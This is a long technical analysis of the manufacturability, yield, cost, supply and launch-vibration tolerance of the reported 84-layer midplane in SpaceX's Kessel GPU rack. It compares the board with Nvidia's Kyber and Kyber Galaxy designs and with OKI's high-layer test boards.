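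The factory can fully test each board before joining the two, so a defect means scrapping half a midplane instead of a whole one. Matthews and colleagues compared costs for a 50-layer board in a model they developed with a cost-analysis firm. The joined version cost $574. A conventional version cost $727 if 80 percent of boards survived the drilling of the outer layers and $612 if 95 percent did, so joining saved 21 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second. The engineers worked for Ormet, which sells the paste. A comparison for 84 layers of M10 could come out differently.

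Every NVLink conductor would have to cross from one half to the other, so the board would need at least 10,368 paste joints, plus those for ground. In tests cited by Matthews and colleagues, joints survived 500 cycles between −55 and 125 °C, and their resistance changed by at most 7.5 percent. Their signal loss was nearly the same as a plated hole's below 10 GHz and slightly higher above it. NVLink needs good performance up to 56 GHz, where small changes in shape matter more. The press-fit holes also complicate the process, because they have to stay open for the pins at one end and sealed against resin at the other.

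Joining also puts the finished boards through the press a second time. In Kelley's data, one common type of 75-micrometer core shrank by 604 micrometers over 610 millimeters in boards pressed once, and by 762 micrometers in boards pressed twice. PCB007 Magazine says low-loss materials generally tolerate repeated pressing poorly because of their chemistry. Joining with paste requires only one extra press cycle, whereas building up a board a few layers at a time requires many.

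### What boards with over 100 layers prove

Factories can already make chip-test boards with more layers than Kessel's. These boards carry signals between a test machine and the chips on a silicon wafer, and they need many layers because thousands of connections converge on a small area. The table compares several of OKI's chip-test boards with an ordinary server board and the estimate for Kessel.

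| Board | Layers | Thickness | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end server motherboard | 15–20 | About 2 mm (estimate) | Usually one pressing |
| Kessel midplane, as reported | 84 | 5.6–9.7 mm (estimate) | Unknown |
| OKI test board, 2015 | 102 | 6.8 mm | Not stated |
| OKI test board, 2025 | 124 | 7.6 mm | One pressing |
| OKI test board, 2026 | 180 | 15 mm | Three 60-layer boards joined |

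The 2015 board was 480 millimeters across, according to OKI, so it was also close in size to a compact midplane. Single boards have progressed slowly since then. OKI's representatives told Shaughnessy that conventional manufacturing is limited to a thickness of about 7.6 millimeters and perhaps 130 layers. OKI (2026) explained that thicker boards make it harder to drill fine holes accurately and to control the impedance of the vias. It therefore joined three boards with a sintering paste to reach 180 layers. Kessel's 84 layers are well below the layer limit, but with 100 micrometers of insulation between layers, the board would exceed the thickness limit.

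The electrical demands also differ. OKI made its 124-layer board from Megtron 6, an older laminate than the M9 and M10 grades, and could use very thin insulation. OKI has not said that the board carries signals at NVLink's speed. Kessel's board would need a less familiar material, wider traces and precise back-drilling from both faces.

The largest difference is the number of boards. A chipmaker can pay a high price for a test board because each one will check many chips, and the manufacturer can spend time inspecting and adjusting each board. OKI's initial yield on the 124-layer board was 60 to 70 percent, which its customers could evidently accept. Asked about the business more broadly, an OKI executive told Shaughnessy that the company is not the right supplier for customers who want "cheap, quick turnaround, thousands of boards."

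SpaceX might need thousands of these boards. At about 200 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of Kessel racks would take 5,000 midplanes, and SpaceX reportedly has several gigawatts of data centers under construction. A specialist such as OKI could plausibly supply boards for prototypes and a first group of satellites. To equip data centers on the ground, SpaceX would need a factory that can repeat the same alignment, plating and drilling depths on every panel, at a scale the test-board business has never required.

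## Yield, cost and the evidence from Nvidia's Kyber board

Yield is the share of manufactured boards that work. If one bad layer ruins a board, and each layer independently comes out good with probability p, a board with n layers has a yield of pⁿ. A fault rate that hardly matters in a server motherboard could then ruin a third or more of Kessel's boards. The table includes both 78 and 156 layers because journalists have given both numbers for the midplane of Nvidia's Kyber rack.

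| Chance that a layer is good | 20 layers | 78 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 82% | 46% | 43% | 21% |

Halving the faults per layer raises yield about as much as halving the number of layers. A 42-layer board with a 99 percent yield per layer has the same 66 percent overall yield as an 84-layer board with 99.5 percent per layer.

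OKI's chip-test board gives a rough idea of p. Its early yield of 60 to 70 percent over 124 layers works out to 99.6 to 99.7 percent per layer. At that rate, 71 to 79 percent of 84-layer boards would work, as would 53 to 64 percent of 156-layer boards. OKI specializes in such boards and used a familiar laminate, so a factory starting with M10 would probably have lower yields at first.

### Faults that don't follow the layer count

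The formula assumes that every fault ruins the board, but the camera inspection before pressing catches many of them. Suppose 2 percent of Kessel's cores have a fault after etching. Without inspection, only 44 percent of boards with 41 cores would be fault-free. If the camera catches 95 percent of the bad cores, the share rises to about 96 percent, and the factory discards only a few thin sheets. The warning in ServerNews that one bad layer can scrap the whole board therefore applies to faults that the camera misses or that arise in the press.

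The formula can be badly wrong because faults in the press are rarely independent. When one core slides out of place, its neighbors may well move too, but the factory still loses only one board. For the batch of 12-layer backplanes described earlier, in which 30 percent failed, the formula gives a yield of 97.1 percent per layer and predicts that only 8 percent of 84-layer boards would work. But misalignment caused most of the failures in that batch, and a factory that corrected it would improve all the layers together.

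The number of drilling and plating faults depends on the number of holes, which depends on the number of signals. Kessel needs 20,736 signal holes. If one hole in 100,000 fails, 81 percent of boards have no bad holes. If one in 10,000 fails, 13 percent of boards have none. Removing layers would not change the number of holes, but it would make each one shorter and easier to plate.

SpaceX might not have to scrap a board over a single broken connection either. The break would disable one of a GPU's 72 pairs, and SpaceX could still use the board if Nvidia's chips and software allow a GPU to run with a pair missing. It could not use a board with a short circuit between power and ground.

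### How Kyber's midplane works

Kyber is the best available test of the idea, because Nvidia has been showing versions of it since March 2025. That year's prototype had four chassis, each with 18 compute blades and its own midplane. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) described the version shown a year later, which had four GPUs in each blade instead of two, so the rack needed only two chassis and two midplanes for the same 144 GPU packages.

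Each midplane therefore serves 72 GPUs, as many as Kessel's would. Every GPU uses 72 of the 80 pairs in its connector, which makes 5,184 pairs. On the other face, each of 12 switch blades plugs three connectors into the board, and each connector uses 144 pairs, for the same total. Kessel would have half as many GPUs as Kyber because it has one midplane instead of two, but its board would need as many signal connections as each Kyber midplane.

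Nvidia calls the board the orthogonal backplane. TheStreet (2026) and other outlets wrote that the compute and switch trays meet at 90 degrees, but Lockwood saw both kinds of blade standing upright in the 2025 prototype. The 2026 switch blade plugs into both midplanes, so it probably stands upright too. "Orthogonal" may only mean that the blades meet the board at a right angle.

Kyber also still contains cables. Patel and colleagues found copper flyover cables inside the switch blades. These run above the blade's circuit board because the distance from the midplane to the switch chips is too long for traces. A rack would have 10,368 cable pairs, with 144 for each of its 72 switch chips. Nvidia was still revising the design, so the final version may differ. Kessel's midplane would also use up much of the loss allowed on each link, so SpaceX might have to put cables in its switch trays, which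 would move the cables out of the spine without eliminating them.

Accounts of the cabled alternative to Kyber exaggerate how much weight the board saves. TheStreet attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate that cabling would take more than 20,000 cables and make the rack over 30 percent heavier. At 72 pairs per GPU, 144 GPUs need 10,368 cables, so the higher count probably includes separate pairs for sending and receiving. Blackwell's spine has 5,184 cables and weighs 32 kilograms. Four times as many cables would weigh about 130 kilograms, or 7 percent of a 1.8-ton rack. Heavier supports would add to that, but hardly enough to reach 30 percent.

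### The reported delay

Jensen Huang held up the Kyber board at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. On 5 July, SemiAnalysis reported in posts on X that Kyber had been delayed into 2028. It blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging" to manufacture, as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. None of the coverage gives a yield or identifies the production step causing trouble.

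The firm also reported that Nvidia had canceled a stopgap called NVL72x2, which would have linked two ordinary racks back to back with copper. In *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙 attributed the cancellation to cloud companies' objections to the unusual design and its maintenance. If both reports are right, Nvidia had no proven way in 2027 to connect more than 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs, its next generation, over NVLink. Nvidia would have had a strong incentive to fix the board quickly, yet still expected to need another year.

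The board may not have been the only cause of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra a week earlier and kept a two-die version. A change that large affects power, cooling and blade layout, any of which could also have delayed the rack.

Nvidia's reply, "Our roadmap is intact," did not mention the board. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treated it as a denial that Kyber could be delayed to 2028. But the roadmap could be intact even if Kyber is late, because Nvidia also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in its existing type of rack. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) similarly reported suppliers in Taiwan as saying that a later Kyber was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. On 15 July, *Nvidia's Huang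 vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huang had promised large deliveries of the current generation without addressing the Kyber delay.

The disagreement was still unresolved in early December, since Kyber was not originally due until 2027. 钛媒体's *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产*, published on 26 November, noted that Nvidia had not confirmed the delay. Five days later Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, which also has a midplane. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes it as a modified Vera Rubin NVL72, so the announcement doesn't show that Nvidia can make the board for the larger Kyber rack.

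### 78 layers or 156

Whether Kessel's 84 layers are a reduction depends on Kyber's layer count. In July, Tom's Hardware cited trade analyses that described Kyber's board as having 78 layers, laminated from three 26-layer sections. 龙 gave the same construction, and 钛媒体 repeated it in late November. But SemiAnalysis, in its post on Kessel that month, said the plan for Kyber was 156 layers.

Since 156 is twice 78, the two numbers are probably related. SemiAnalysis might have added up the layers of the rack's two midplanes, or Nvidia might have planned to join two 78-layer boards into one. No outlet has reported either explanation, and Nvidia has not published a layer count.

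The 156-layer figure seems to be for a single board, because SemiAnalysis compared it directly with the 84 layers of Kessel's only midplane and argued that fewer layers are easier to manufacture. Its March article described two midplanes per Kyber rack, so its analysts should have known that a total for both would be the wrong comparison. A single board with 156 layers would almost certainly have to be joined. With 75 micrometers of insulation between layers, it would be about 14 millimeters thick, nearly twice what OKI considers the limit for conventional manufacturing.

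The number of connections fits 78 layers better than 156. The rough routing estimate for Kessel gave 73 layers for 5,184 pairs, and 109 in its most crowded case. A Kyber midplane has the same number of pairs, so 156 layers seems excessive unless Nvidia uses many of them for power, extra shielding or unusually wide traces.

The trade analyses behind the 78-layer figure are not very reliable. According to 龙, they also give a trace width of 25 micrometers or less. A trace that narrow would lose about 4 decibels per inch in the copper alone, several times as much as the traces considered earlier, so the signal would barely cross a board this large.

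The 156-layer figure probably refers to Kyber's whole joined board, so Kessel's 84 layers are probably a reduction. An even split of 78 layers per half is only a guess. If Kyber's board has just 78 layers in total, Kessel's has six more, and SemiAnalysis's main reason for thinking Kessel's board is easier to make no longer holds.

Even a real reduction may help less than the yield formula suggests, because a factory can test the parts of a joined board before combining them. At a yield of 99.5 percent per layer, 88 percent of 26-layer sections would work, compared with 66 percent of 84-layer boards pressed in one piece. A Kyber board built from fully tested 26-layer sections would waste less material than Kessel's if the joining succeeded more than about 75 percent of the time. Kessel's manufacturer could use the same method. According to 钛媒体, the Chinese company Victory Giant (胜宏科技) is exploring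 it for boards with more than 70 layers, using copper paste.

### Whether a smaller board is easier to make

Kessel's board could be easier to make than Kyber's because it may be smaller, whatever Kyber's layer count is. Dust, scratches and pinholes can occur anywhere on a layer, so a larger layer has more of them. Tom's Hardware gives Kyber's board an area of nearly one square meter. A rack is about 0.6 meters wide, so a single board of that size would be about 1.7 meters tall. The figure more likely covers both midplanes, at about half a square meter each. A compact Kessel board of 540 by 457 millimeters would have about half the area of one Kyber midplane.

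The estimates below assume 0.02 fatal faults per square meter of patterned copper, a rate chosen to give Kessel the same 66 percent yield as in the earlier table.

| Board | Layers | Area of one layer | Patterned copper in total | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessel, compact version | 84 | 0.25 m² | 21 m² | 66% |
| Kyber, lower layer count | 78 | 0.5 m² | 39 m² | 46% |
| Kyber, higher layer count | 156 | 0.5 m² | 78 m² | 21% |

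A smaller board also shrinks by a smaller distance in the press, which makes the layers easier to align. These advantages would be smaller if the trays were as far apart as in Nvidia's ground rack.

All 5,184 pairs still have to fit in the smaller area, and with fewer layers, each layer has to carry more of them. The designer then has to use narrower traces or reduce the shielding, and both make the signals worse. SemiAnalysis probably meant this when it said, in IThome's account, that a board with fewer layers needs a better material. Since most of the loss is in the copper, SpaceX would also need smoother foil or shorter signal paths.

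SemiAnalysis was right to leave the result open. A smaller board probably improves the yield, but Kessel's supplier would have to learn to work with a new laminate at the same time.

### The supply of boards and laminate

SpaceX would be ordering during a shortage. On 19 November the Global Electronics Association, an industry body, warned that orders for circuit boards had risen 56.1 percent in a year and shipments only 13.3 percent. Boards with many layers took 16 to 20 weeks or longer to arrive. The association expected the shortage to last at least through the first half of 2027, with clear relief only around the middle of 2028, 钛媒体 reported.

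Such lead times slow development as well as production. A factory typically needs several batches to learn how a new laminate shrinks. Three rounds of prototypes at 16 to 20 weeks each would take about a year. A customer can often pay for faster prototypes, but not if the factory is waiting for laminate.

M10 is even harder to get than the boards, since mass production may not start until 2027 or 2028. No supplier has published a price. An unsigned article on longform.social says three companies are taking part in Nvidia's tests: a Chinese manufacturer new to the program, a manufacturer based in Taiwan, and Elite Material. The article is weak evidence, but SpaceX would benefit if more than one supplier were approved. For now, the material makers have the stronger position. I-Connect007 wrote that Rubin's materials upgrade was restoring their bargaining power, and that the value of the circuit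 boards in each server had more than doubled.

The amount of M10 SpaceX would need depends on whether Kessel goes into a data center or satellites. Each board has 83 layers of insulation, which total about 23 square meters on a panel of 457 by 610 millimeters. At a yield of 66 percent, the factory would have to start 7,600 boards to supply the 5,000 racks in a gigawatt data center, using about 176,000 square meters of M10. Supplying 100 satellites would take about 3,500 square meters. Test production of a new laminate might cover the satellites, but the data center would need a supplier already in full production.

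More investment won't add capacity quickly either. Board makers have invested at least $10 billion in new factories in Southeast Asia over three years, and at least as much in China, but they can't use the new lines without laminate, glass cloth and copper foil. Victory Giant can already make boards with more than 100 layers, but its main customers want slightly more for 2027 than it can produce, and its orders for the most complex types extend into 2028.

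### What a board would cost

ServerNews and Cailian's article on 凤凰网 both predict that M10 will raise material costs. Whether Kessel's laminate costs more per working board than Kyber's depends on how many layers Kyber's board has. The following comparison assumes boards of equal area and a yield of 99.5 percent per layer, and it includes the material in scrapped boards. Each working 84-layer Kessel board then uses 128 layers of laminate. If Kyber's board has 156 layers pressed in one piece, each working board uses 341, and Kessel's laminate would cost more only if M10 were more than about 2.7 times as expensive as M9. If Kyber's board has 78 layers, each working board uses 115, and Kessel's laminate would cost more even if M10 and M9 were the same price.

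No one has published a price for the finished board. For example, if the factory spent $20,000 on every board it started, each working board would cost about $30,500 at a yield of 66 percent and $46,500 at 43 percent. A rack with 72 Rubin GPUs costs millions of dollars, so a low yield could cost SpaceX less than leaving the GPUs idle during a long wait for boards.

The savings on cables are also uncertain, and SpaceX would still have to buy connectors for every tray. ServerNews concluded that a board may simplify assembly but will do little to reduce production costs. In its view, the project makes economic sense only if the savings from buying components independently and removing the cables cover the cost of the board.

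A fault costs more the later it is found. If the electrical test finds it, the factory loses only a bare board. A fault that occurs only at full speed may not be found until the connectors are in place, and removing them for reuse is slow and risky. Once the rack is running, a technician would have to pull out all 27 trays to replace the midplane. In an NVL72, the same fault might mean replacing one of four cable cartridges.

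### Buying chips instead of finished boards

Kessel would also change what SpaceX buys from Nvidia. In the Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia supplies compute boards with the chips already mounted, which IThome calls L6 boards after the server industry's numbering of assembly stages. SpaceX reportedly wants to buy the chip packages and have its own boards made. It would still get its GPUs, CPUs, switches and network components from Nvidia. SpaceX would source most of the other categories in SemiAnalysis' parts model of the rack, including circuit boards, connectors, cold plates, power supplies and the chassis.

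Large customers already modify Nvidia's racks. Patel and colleagues described dozens of variants of the Blackwell rack in 2024, and cloud companies often install their own network cards. Replacing the compute board is a bigger step, and the midplane may require it. Nvidia designed its boards for a cable spine, but SpaceX needs the GPUs as close as possible to the midplane to limit signal loss, and it needs a tray that fits the compact rack.

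SpaceX could choose among board manufacturers and negotiate prices with them. It would have less influence over chip prices, since ServerNews reports that Elon Musk has named Nvidia as the company's only supplier of AI accelerators. Nvidia would keep the chip revenue but lose the board sales and, as Cailian's article points out, some of its influence over suppliers. That influence helps customers in a shortage, because a board maker with no spare capacity has more reason to favor Nvidia, which buys for the whole market, than a single company with a new and difficult design.

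SpaceX would also take on the risk that the parts don't work together. Nvidia now designs both ends of every NVLink connection and specifies what lies between them. In Kessel, a link with too many errors could have a fault in the chip, the compute board, a connector or the midplane, each from a different company, and SpaceX would have to find out which. It would have to pay for assembly mistakes too. A factory that damages a GPU while soldering it to a new board could lose a part worth more than the midplane.

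## Kyber Galaxy and how far it confirms the report

On 1 December 2026, three weeks after the Kessel post, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy at its GTC conference in Washington, D.C. The machine has 72 Rubin GPUs and a circuit board in place of the cable spine. Nvidia is designing it with SpaceX, whose Starmind satellites will carry it into low Earth orbit.

Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, the same numbers as the ground rack. Nvidia's release and *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) both give 36 CPUs. Voltgrid News noticed that CNBC had reported 32, which is probably a mistake, since 32 CPUs don't divide evenly among 18 compute blades.

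Nvidia's technical post gives a third of the ground rack's mass and volume as a target. Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who presented the system, was less cautious and told journalists that it is about three times smaller in size and weight. Voltgrid News reports that Reuters put the weight at about 0.5 tonnes, and that Nvidia promises in its release the ground rack's "compute density" in a third of the size. Nvidia presumably meant the same amount of computing, since 72 GPUs in a third of the space would be three times as dense.

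When NVIDIA (2026) announced the adapted NVL72 for Starmind on 24 August, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "has designed" the system with Nvidia, with launch planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 and "significant scale in 2028". The Taiwanese site KOCPC, which reproduced the post, reported that he also called the design simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than a traditional rack. Nvidia's December announcement gives only 2027 as the launch date.

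A launch in late 2027 leaves little time to develop a difficult board. SpaceX needs the flight unit some months earlier to install and test it, so the midplane probably has to work by the middle of the year. At the lead times that board makers were quoting in November, only one or two rounds of prototypes would fit. Unless the first boards already exist or are on order, the launch date will probably slip. The published pictures don't show whether any boards exist. GeekRadar used an Nvidia rendering, and Voltgrid News warned that its illustration was not a photograph of the hardware.

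### Whether Kyber Galaxy is Kessel

The two descriptions agree on the machine and differ mostly on who sells it and where it will run.

| | Kessel, as reported | Kyber Galaxy, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 Rubin GPUs, probably 36 Vera CPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs |
| Units | 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays | 18 compute blades, 9 switch blades |
| Link between them | Passive midplane | "Cableless" midplane |
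| Designer | SpaceX | Nvidia and SpaceX together |
| Supplier of the computing system | SpaceX, using Nvidia's chips | Nvidia |
| Users | SpaceX | SpaceX, and potentially other space companies |
| Place of use | Ground and orbit | Orbit |

Most of the matches are weak evidence. Any machine derived from an NVL72 is likely to have 72 GPUs, 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, and SpaceX's wish to put one in orbit had been public since August. The midplane is stronger evidence because SemiAnalysis described it three weeks before Nvidia's announcement, when Musk's words "simpler" and "lighter" could have fitted many other designs, including a shorter cable spine. SemiAnalysis had also called Kessel a "mini Kyber", and Nvidia then named its own system after Kyber, although the system uses the current rack's chips. SemiAnalysis very likely had a source who knew about a real SpaceX project.

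The supply arrangements are the best reason to think that Kyber Galaxy and Kessel are separate. SpaceX reportedly wants to buy Nvidia's chip packages and choose its own suppliers for the boards. Nvidia's product page describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which Nvidia provides the computing system and its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, also reported that other AI spacecraft might use Kyber Galaxy, whereas nobody has suggested that SpaceX would sell Kessel. The product page also lists a smaller version of Kyber Galaxy, in the class of Nvidia's four-GPU NVL4, so only the larger version could be Kessel.

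These differences may be smaller than they look. Nvidia describes Kyber Galaxy as a reference architecture, a design that other companies can build on. SpaceX could take the jointly designed layout, order the boards from its own suppliers and use the result on the ground as well. Kessel would then be SpaceX's version of Kyber Galaxy, and SemiAnalysis and Nvidia could both be right.

It would also be odd for SpaceX to develop two unrelated midplanes for the same 72 GPUs at the same time. Each would need its own prototypes, connector layout and trays, during a shortage of this kind of board. *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (James, 2026) reported that SpaceX's first AI satellite takes interchangeable chip payloads. That would let SpaceX fly both designs or swap in newer chips later, but it gives the company little reason to design the same computer twice.

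The names also hint slightly at a connection. Kyber crystals and the planet Kessel both come from *Star Wars*, so the two names could belong to one family of code names. But SpaceX may have picked "Kessel" without Nvidia, since Musk had already named the Falcon rockets after the Millennium Falcon, the ship famous for the Kessel Run.

The name Kessel doesn't appear in Musk's August post, his statement in the December release, or GeekRadar's account of the announcement. It still seems most likely that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy share a design and that Kessel is SpaceX's variant. They seem less likely to be exactly the same product, because SemiAnalysis would then have to be wrong about both the purchasing plan and the use on the ground.

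The announcement gives much less support to the 84-layer figure. Nvidia's product page doesn't mention the midplane, and GeekRadar, which worked from Nvidia's technical post, describes what the midplane connects but not its layer count or laminate. SemiAnalysis's figures apply to both Kessel and Kyber Galaxy if the two share a board, but if they share only a layout, Nvidia's board could have 60 or 110 layers and still match the announcement.

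### How much of the missing tonne was cable

Three times 0.5 tonnes is 1.5 tonnes, somewhat less than the 1.8 tons reported for the Blackwell rack. If those are American short tons, the Blackwell rack weighs 1.63 tonnes and a third of that is 0.54 tonnes, which is close to 0.5. Either way, Nvidia and SpaceX have to remove between 1.0 and 1.2 tonnes.

A board has to replace the cable spine, which weighs 32 kilograms. The compact version considered earlier, 540 by 457 millimeters and 7.7 millimeters thick, would weigh roughly 5 kilograms. Its 84 layers of copper foil would weigh 1.9 kilograms if about 60 percent of the metal is left after etching, and laminate at about 2 grams per cubic centimeter would add 3.4 kilograms. A board for trays at the ground rack's spacing, 800 by 500 millimeters and thick enough for wide traces throughout, would weigh about 12 kilograms.

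Replacing the spine with the compact board therefore saves at most 27 kilograms, less than 3 percent of the missing tonne. The real saving is smaller, because the spine's 32 kilograms include its connectors, and the midplane also needs connectors on both faces. The board wouldn't eliminate all of the 45 kilograms of steel that Nvidia added to the Blackwell frame, because the trays still have to be forced into their connectors. Even if it did, the total saving would be only 72 kilograms, or about 7 percent.

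The power equipment is a more promising source of savings. In a ground rack, power shelves convert the building's alternating current into the direct current that the trays use. Solar arrays already produce direct current. A satellite still has to regulate it and match the voltage, but the spacecraft's builder may supply that equipment. GeekRadar points out that the one-third targets cover only the compute package, so anything that moves from the rack to the spacecraft counts as a saving even though the rocket still has to lift it.

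A satellite may also run the chips at lower power. Nvidia rates the ground rack at 156, 187 or 227 kilowatts, depending on the operating profile, but has published no power figure for Kyber Galaxy. James reported that SpaceX's first AI satellite would provide 120 kilowatts for computing, with peaks of 150. If the Starmind satellite that carries Kyber Galaxy has the same limits, the 72 GPUs will run below the lowest ground profile. At 50 volts, 120 kilowatts requires 2,400 amperes, about half of what the rack needs at 227 kilowatts, so the metal bars that distribute the current could be much lighter. Each satellite could then seldom sustain the 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion operations per second) that Nvidia advertises for it.

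The frame and the coolant manifolds (the pipes that feed every tray) should shrink too. A ground rack is freestanding, so it has to survive shipping and support its own weight on a few feet or wheels. In a satellite, the spacecraft's structure can carry part of the load, although the mountings have to withstand launch.

All of this together probably isn't enough. Suppose the frame, power shelves, manifolds, metal bars and spine weigh 600 kilograms, which is a high guess, in a rack of 1,630 kilograms. The 27 trays then weigh 1,030 kilograms, or about 38 each. If the structure, pipes and midplane of the 540-kilogram orbital version weigh only 100 kilograms, each tray can weigh about 16. The trays would then have to lose about 590 kilograms, more than half their mass, while everything else loses 500.

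The ground rack's trays have little loose equipment left to remove, since NVIDIA described them in July as having no cables, fans or hoses. Weight savings would have to come from thinner chassis walls, aluminum in place of steel, lighter cold plates (the liquid-cooled blocks that sit on the chips), and perhaps smaller circuit boards. Removing the small midplane and the network modules at the front of each compute tray would also help, if a satellite needs fewer network connections than a rack in a data center. Lower power makes some of these changes easier, because a cooler chip can use a smaller cold plate.

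Musk was probably right that the design is lighter than a traditional rack, but the midplane is a minor reason. An NVL72 stripped down the same way, but with its cable spine left in, would weigh perhaps 5 percent more than Kyber Galaxy.

### Why the board saves more space than weight

The ground rack is about 0.6 meters wide, 1.2 deep and 2.2 tall, which gives a volume of about 1.6 cubic meters. A third of that is 0.53 cubic meters. The table shows one way to reach that volume, assuming compute trays 0.8 meters deep, switch trays half as deep, and 0.1 meters between them for the midplane, pipes and power contacts. None of these depths has been published for either orbital design.

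| Arrangement | Height | Depth | Volume | Share of the ground rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ground rack | 2.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.58 m³ | 100% |
| Only its 27 tray slots, with the cable spine | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.86 m³ | 55% |
| 18 slots, with switch trays behind a midplane | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 0.62 m³ | 39% |
| The same, with trays 37 mm apart instead of 44 | 0.67 m | 1.3 m | 0.52 m³ | 33% |

The largest saving, 45 percent of the ground rack's volume, comes from leaving out the power shelves, network switches and empty space that take up nearly half of its height. This saving doesn't depend on the board. The midplane saves another 16 percentage points, about a quarter of the whole reduction. Its share is smaller if a better cable layout could recover some of the space at the back of the rack. Without the 132-millimeter extension there, the version with the spine would take up 49 percent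 of the ground rack's volume, and the midplane would save only 10 points. The midplane's share would also shrink if the switch trays were 0.6 meters deep instead of 0.4, because the midplane version would then take up 45 percent.

Even 10 points is about 15 percent of the volume saved, several times the board's share of the mass. Cable is light, but it needs room to bend, and the cartridges need supports and space for a technician to remove them. More importantly, a single stack gives every switch tray a slot as deep as a compute tray's, whether or not it needs one. With a board in the middle, the designer can choose the two depths separately.

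Saving volume also saves some mass, because a shorter enclosure has smaller walls and shorter pipes and power bars. If the enclosure around the trays weighs 60 kilograms, for example, making it a quarter smaller might save another 10 or 15 kilograms. That could equal the difference in mass between the spine and the board, though it is still tiny compared with a tonne.

Volume can also matter in itself, because satellites have to fit inside the rocket and a bulky computer leaves less room for folded solar arrays and radiators. Buck described Kyber Galaxy as typical in size for a commercial satellite payload, which suggests that Nvidia wanted companies other than SpaceX to be able to fit it into their spacecraft.

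The small size also makes the midplane more believable, because shorter traces lose less signal. With trays 37 millimeters apart and the switch trays packed at mid-height, the longest trace on the best board considered earlier would lose 19 decibels instead of 23. Designers of an orbital system have a reason to pack the trays that tightly even apart from signal loss. A data center operator gains less from a smaller rack, because the building has to supply the same power and cooling whatever the rack's size.

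## Whether a board withstands launch better than cables

The mechanical argument for the board is that it holds every signal path in place during launch, when hard shaking can make thousands of cables shift, rub against each other and work loose at their ends. A computer with a board should therefore reach orbit in better condition. But the cables in Nvidia's spine are light and easy to support, and both designs depend on the same kind of connector, so the board's advantage may be small.

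### How hard a rocket shakes its payload

Engine thrust presses on a satellite for minutes. Exhaust noise and turbulent air also shake the rocket, and its structure passes the shaking to the satellite as random vibration, a mixture of many frequencies. Engineers specify the vibration at each frequency in g²/Hz, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the overall strength in g rms, a type of average.

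SpaceX's *Falcon Users Guide* (2025) gives a highest expected vibration level of 0.0044 g²/Hz up to 100 Hz, rising to 0.03 g²/Hz between 800 and 925 Hz. The upper-stage engine causes most of the vibration in that higher range. The total across all frequencies is 5.13 g rms. These values come from flight measurements at the top of the fitting that holds the satellite. The satellite's structure can amplify the vibration before it reaches a computer inside.

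NASA's general test standard for spacecraft, GEVS, sets higher vibration levels for equipment whose exact environment is still unknown. A unit of up to 22.7 kilograms has to withstand 0.16 g²/Hz between 50 and 800 Hz, and 14.1 g rms overall, for one minute in each of three directions. The level falls with weight, to 0.02 g²/Hz for anything over 182 kilograms. Kyber Galaxy, at about half a tonne, would be in the heaviest class if Nvidia and SpaceX tested it as one unit. These levels include a 3 dB safety margin, which doubles the g²/Hz figure. NASA's *Vibroacoustic Qualification Testing of Payloads, Subsystems, and Components* credits such tests with preventing failures from stress, fatigue and poor workmanship.

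SpaceX would probably need Starship, its largest rocket, to launch these satellites in large numbers. SpaceX's *Starship Users Guide* (2020) is preliminary and has no table for random vibration. It lists noise of 137.7 dB, close to the 137.9 dB in a Falcon 9 without sound-absorbing blankets, but more of Starship's noise is at low frequencies. At 100 Hz, Starship is 5.5 dB louder, or nearly twice the sound pressure. If vibration rose in proportion to the sound's power, the Falcon 9's 0.0044 g²/Hz would become about 0.016, still below NASA's 0.02 for heavy units. This estimate is rough because sound isn't the only cause of vibration at that frequency.

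The noise exerts little direct force on the board. At 137.7 dB the pressure is about 150 pascals, which produces a force of 38 newtons on a quarter of a square meter, equal to the weight of about 4 kilograms. The noise is a greater risk to large, light surfaces such as solar arrays.

The satellite also receives a shock when it separates from the rocket. Both SpaceX guides list this as up to 1,000 g at the separation point for frequencies of 1,000 Hz and above. Shocks at these frequencies mainly threaten small, brittle parts, and a passive board has few of those. For something with a natural frequency of 100 Hz, the limits are 20 g on Starship and 30 g on Falcon, and the joints between the separation point and the computer should absorb part of the shock.

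### How far the board would bend

A board supported at its edges has a natural frequency at which it bounces most easily. Miles' equation estimates how strongly it responds to random vibration:

response in g rms = √(π/2 × natural frequency × amplification × input density)

The amplification is the ratio of the board's motion to its support's motion at the natural frequency. With a natural frequency of 100 Hz, an amplification of 10 and an input of 0.1 g²/Hz, the response is √(1.571 × 100 × 10 × 0.1), or about 12.5 g rms. Random vibration has peaks well above its rms value, and NASA tells designers to allow for at least three times that value, or about 38 g here.

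Dividing the acceleration by (2π × frequency)² gives the distance moved. In this example the middle of the board moves up to 0.93 millimeters in each direction relative to its frame. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

| Input near 100 Hz | Density (g²/Hz) | Response (g rms) | Peak response (g) | Peak movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, highest expected in flight | 0.0044 | 2.6 | 8 | 0.20 mm |
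| NASA's minimum for a unit over 182 kg | 0.01 | 4.0 | 12 | 0.30 mm |
| NASA's general level, over 182 kg | 0.02 | 5.6 | 17 | 0.42 mm |
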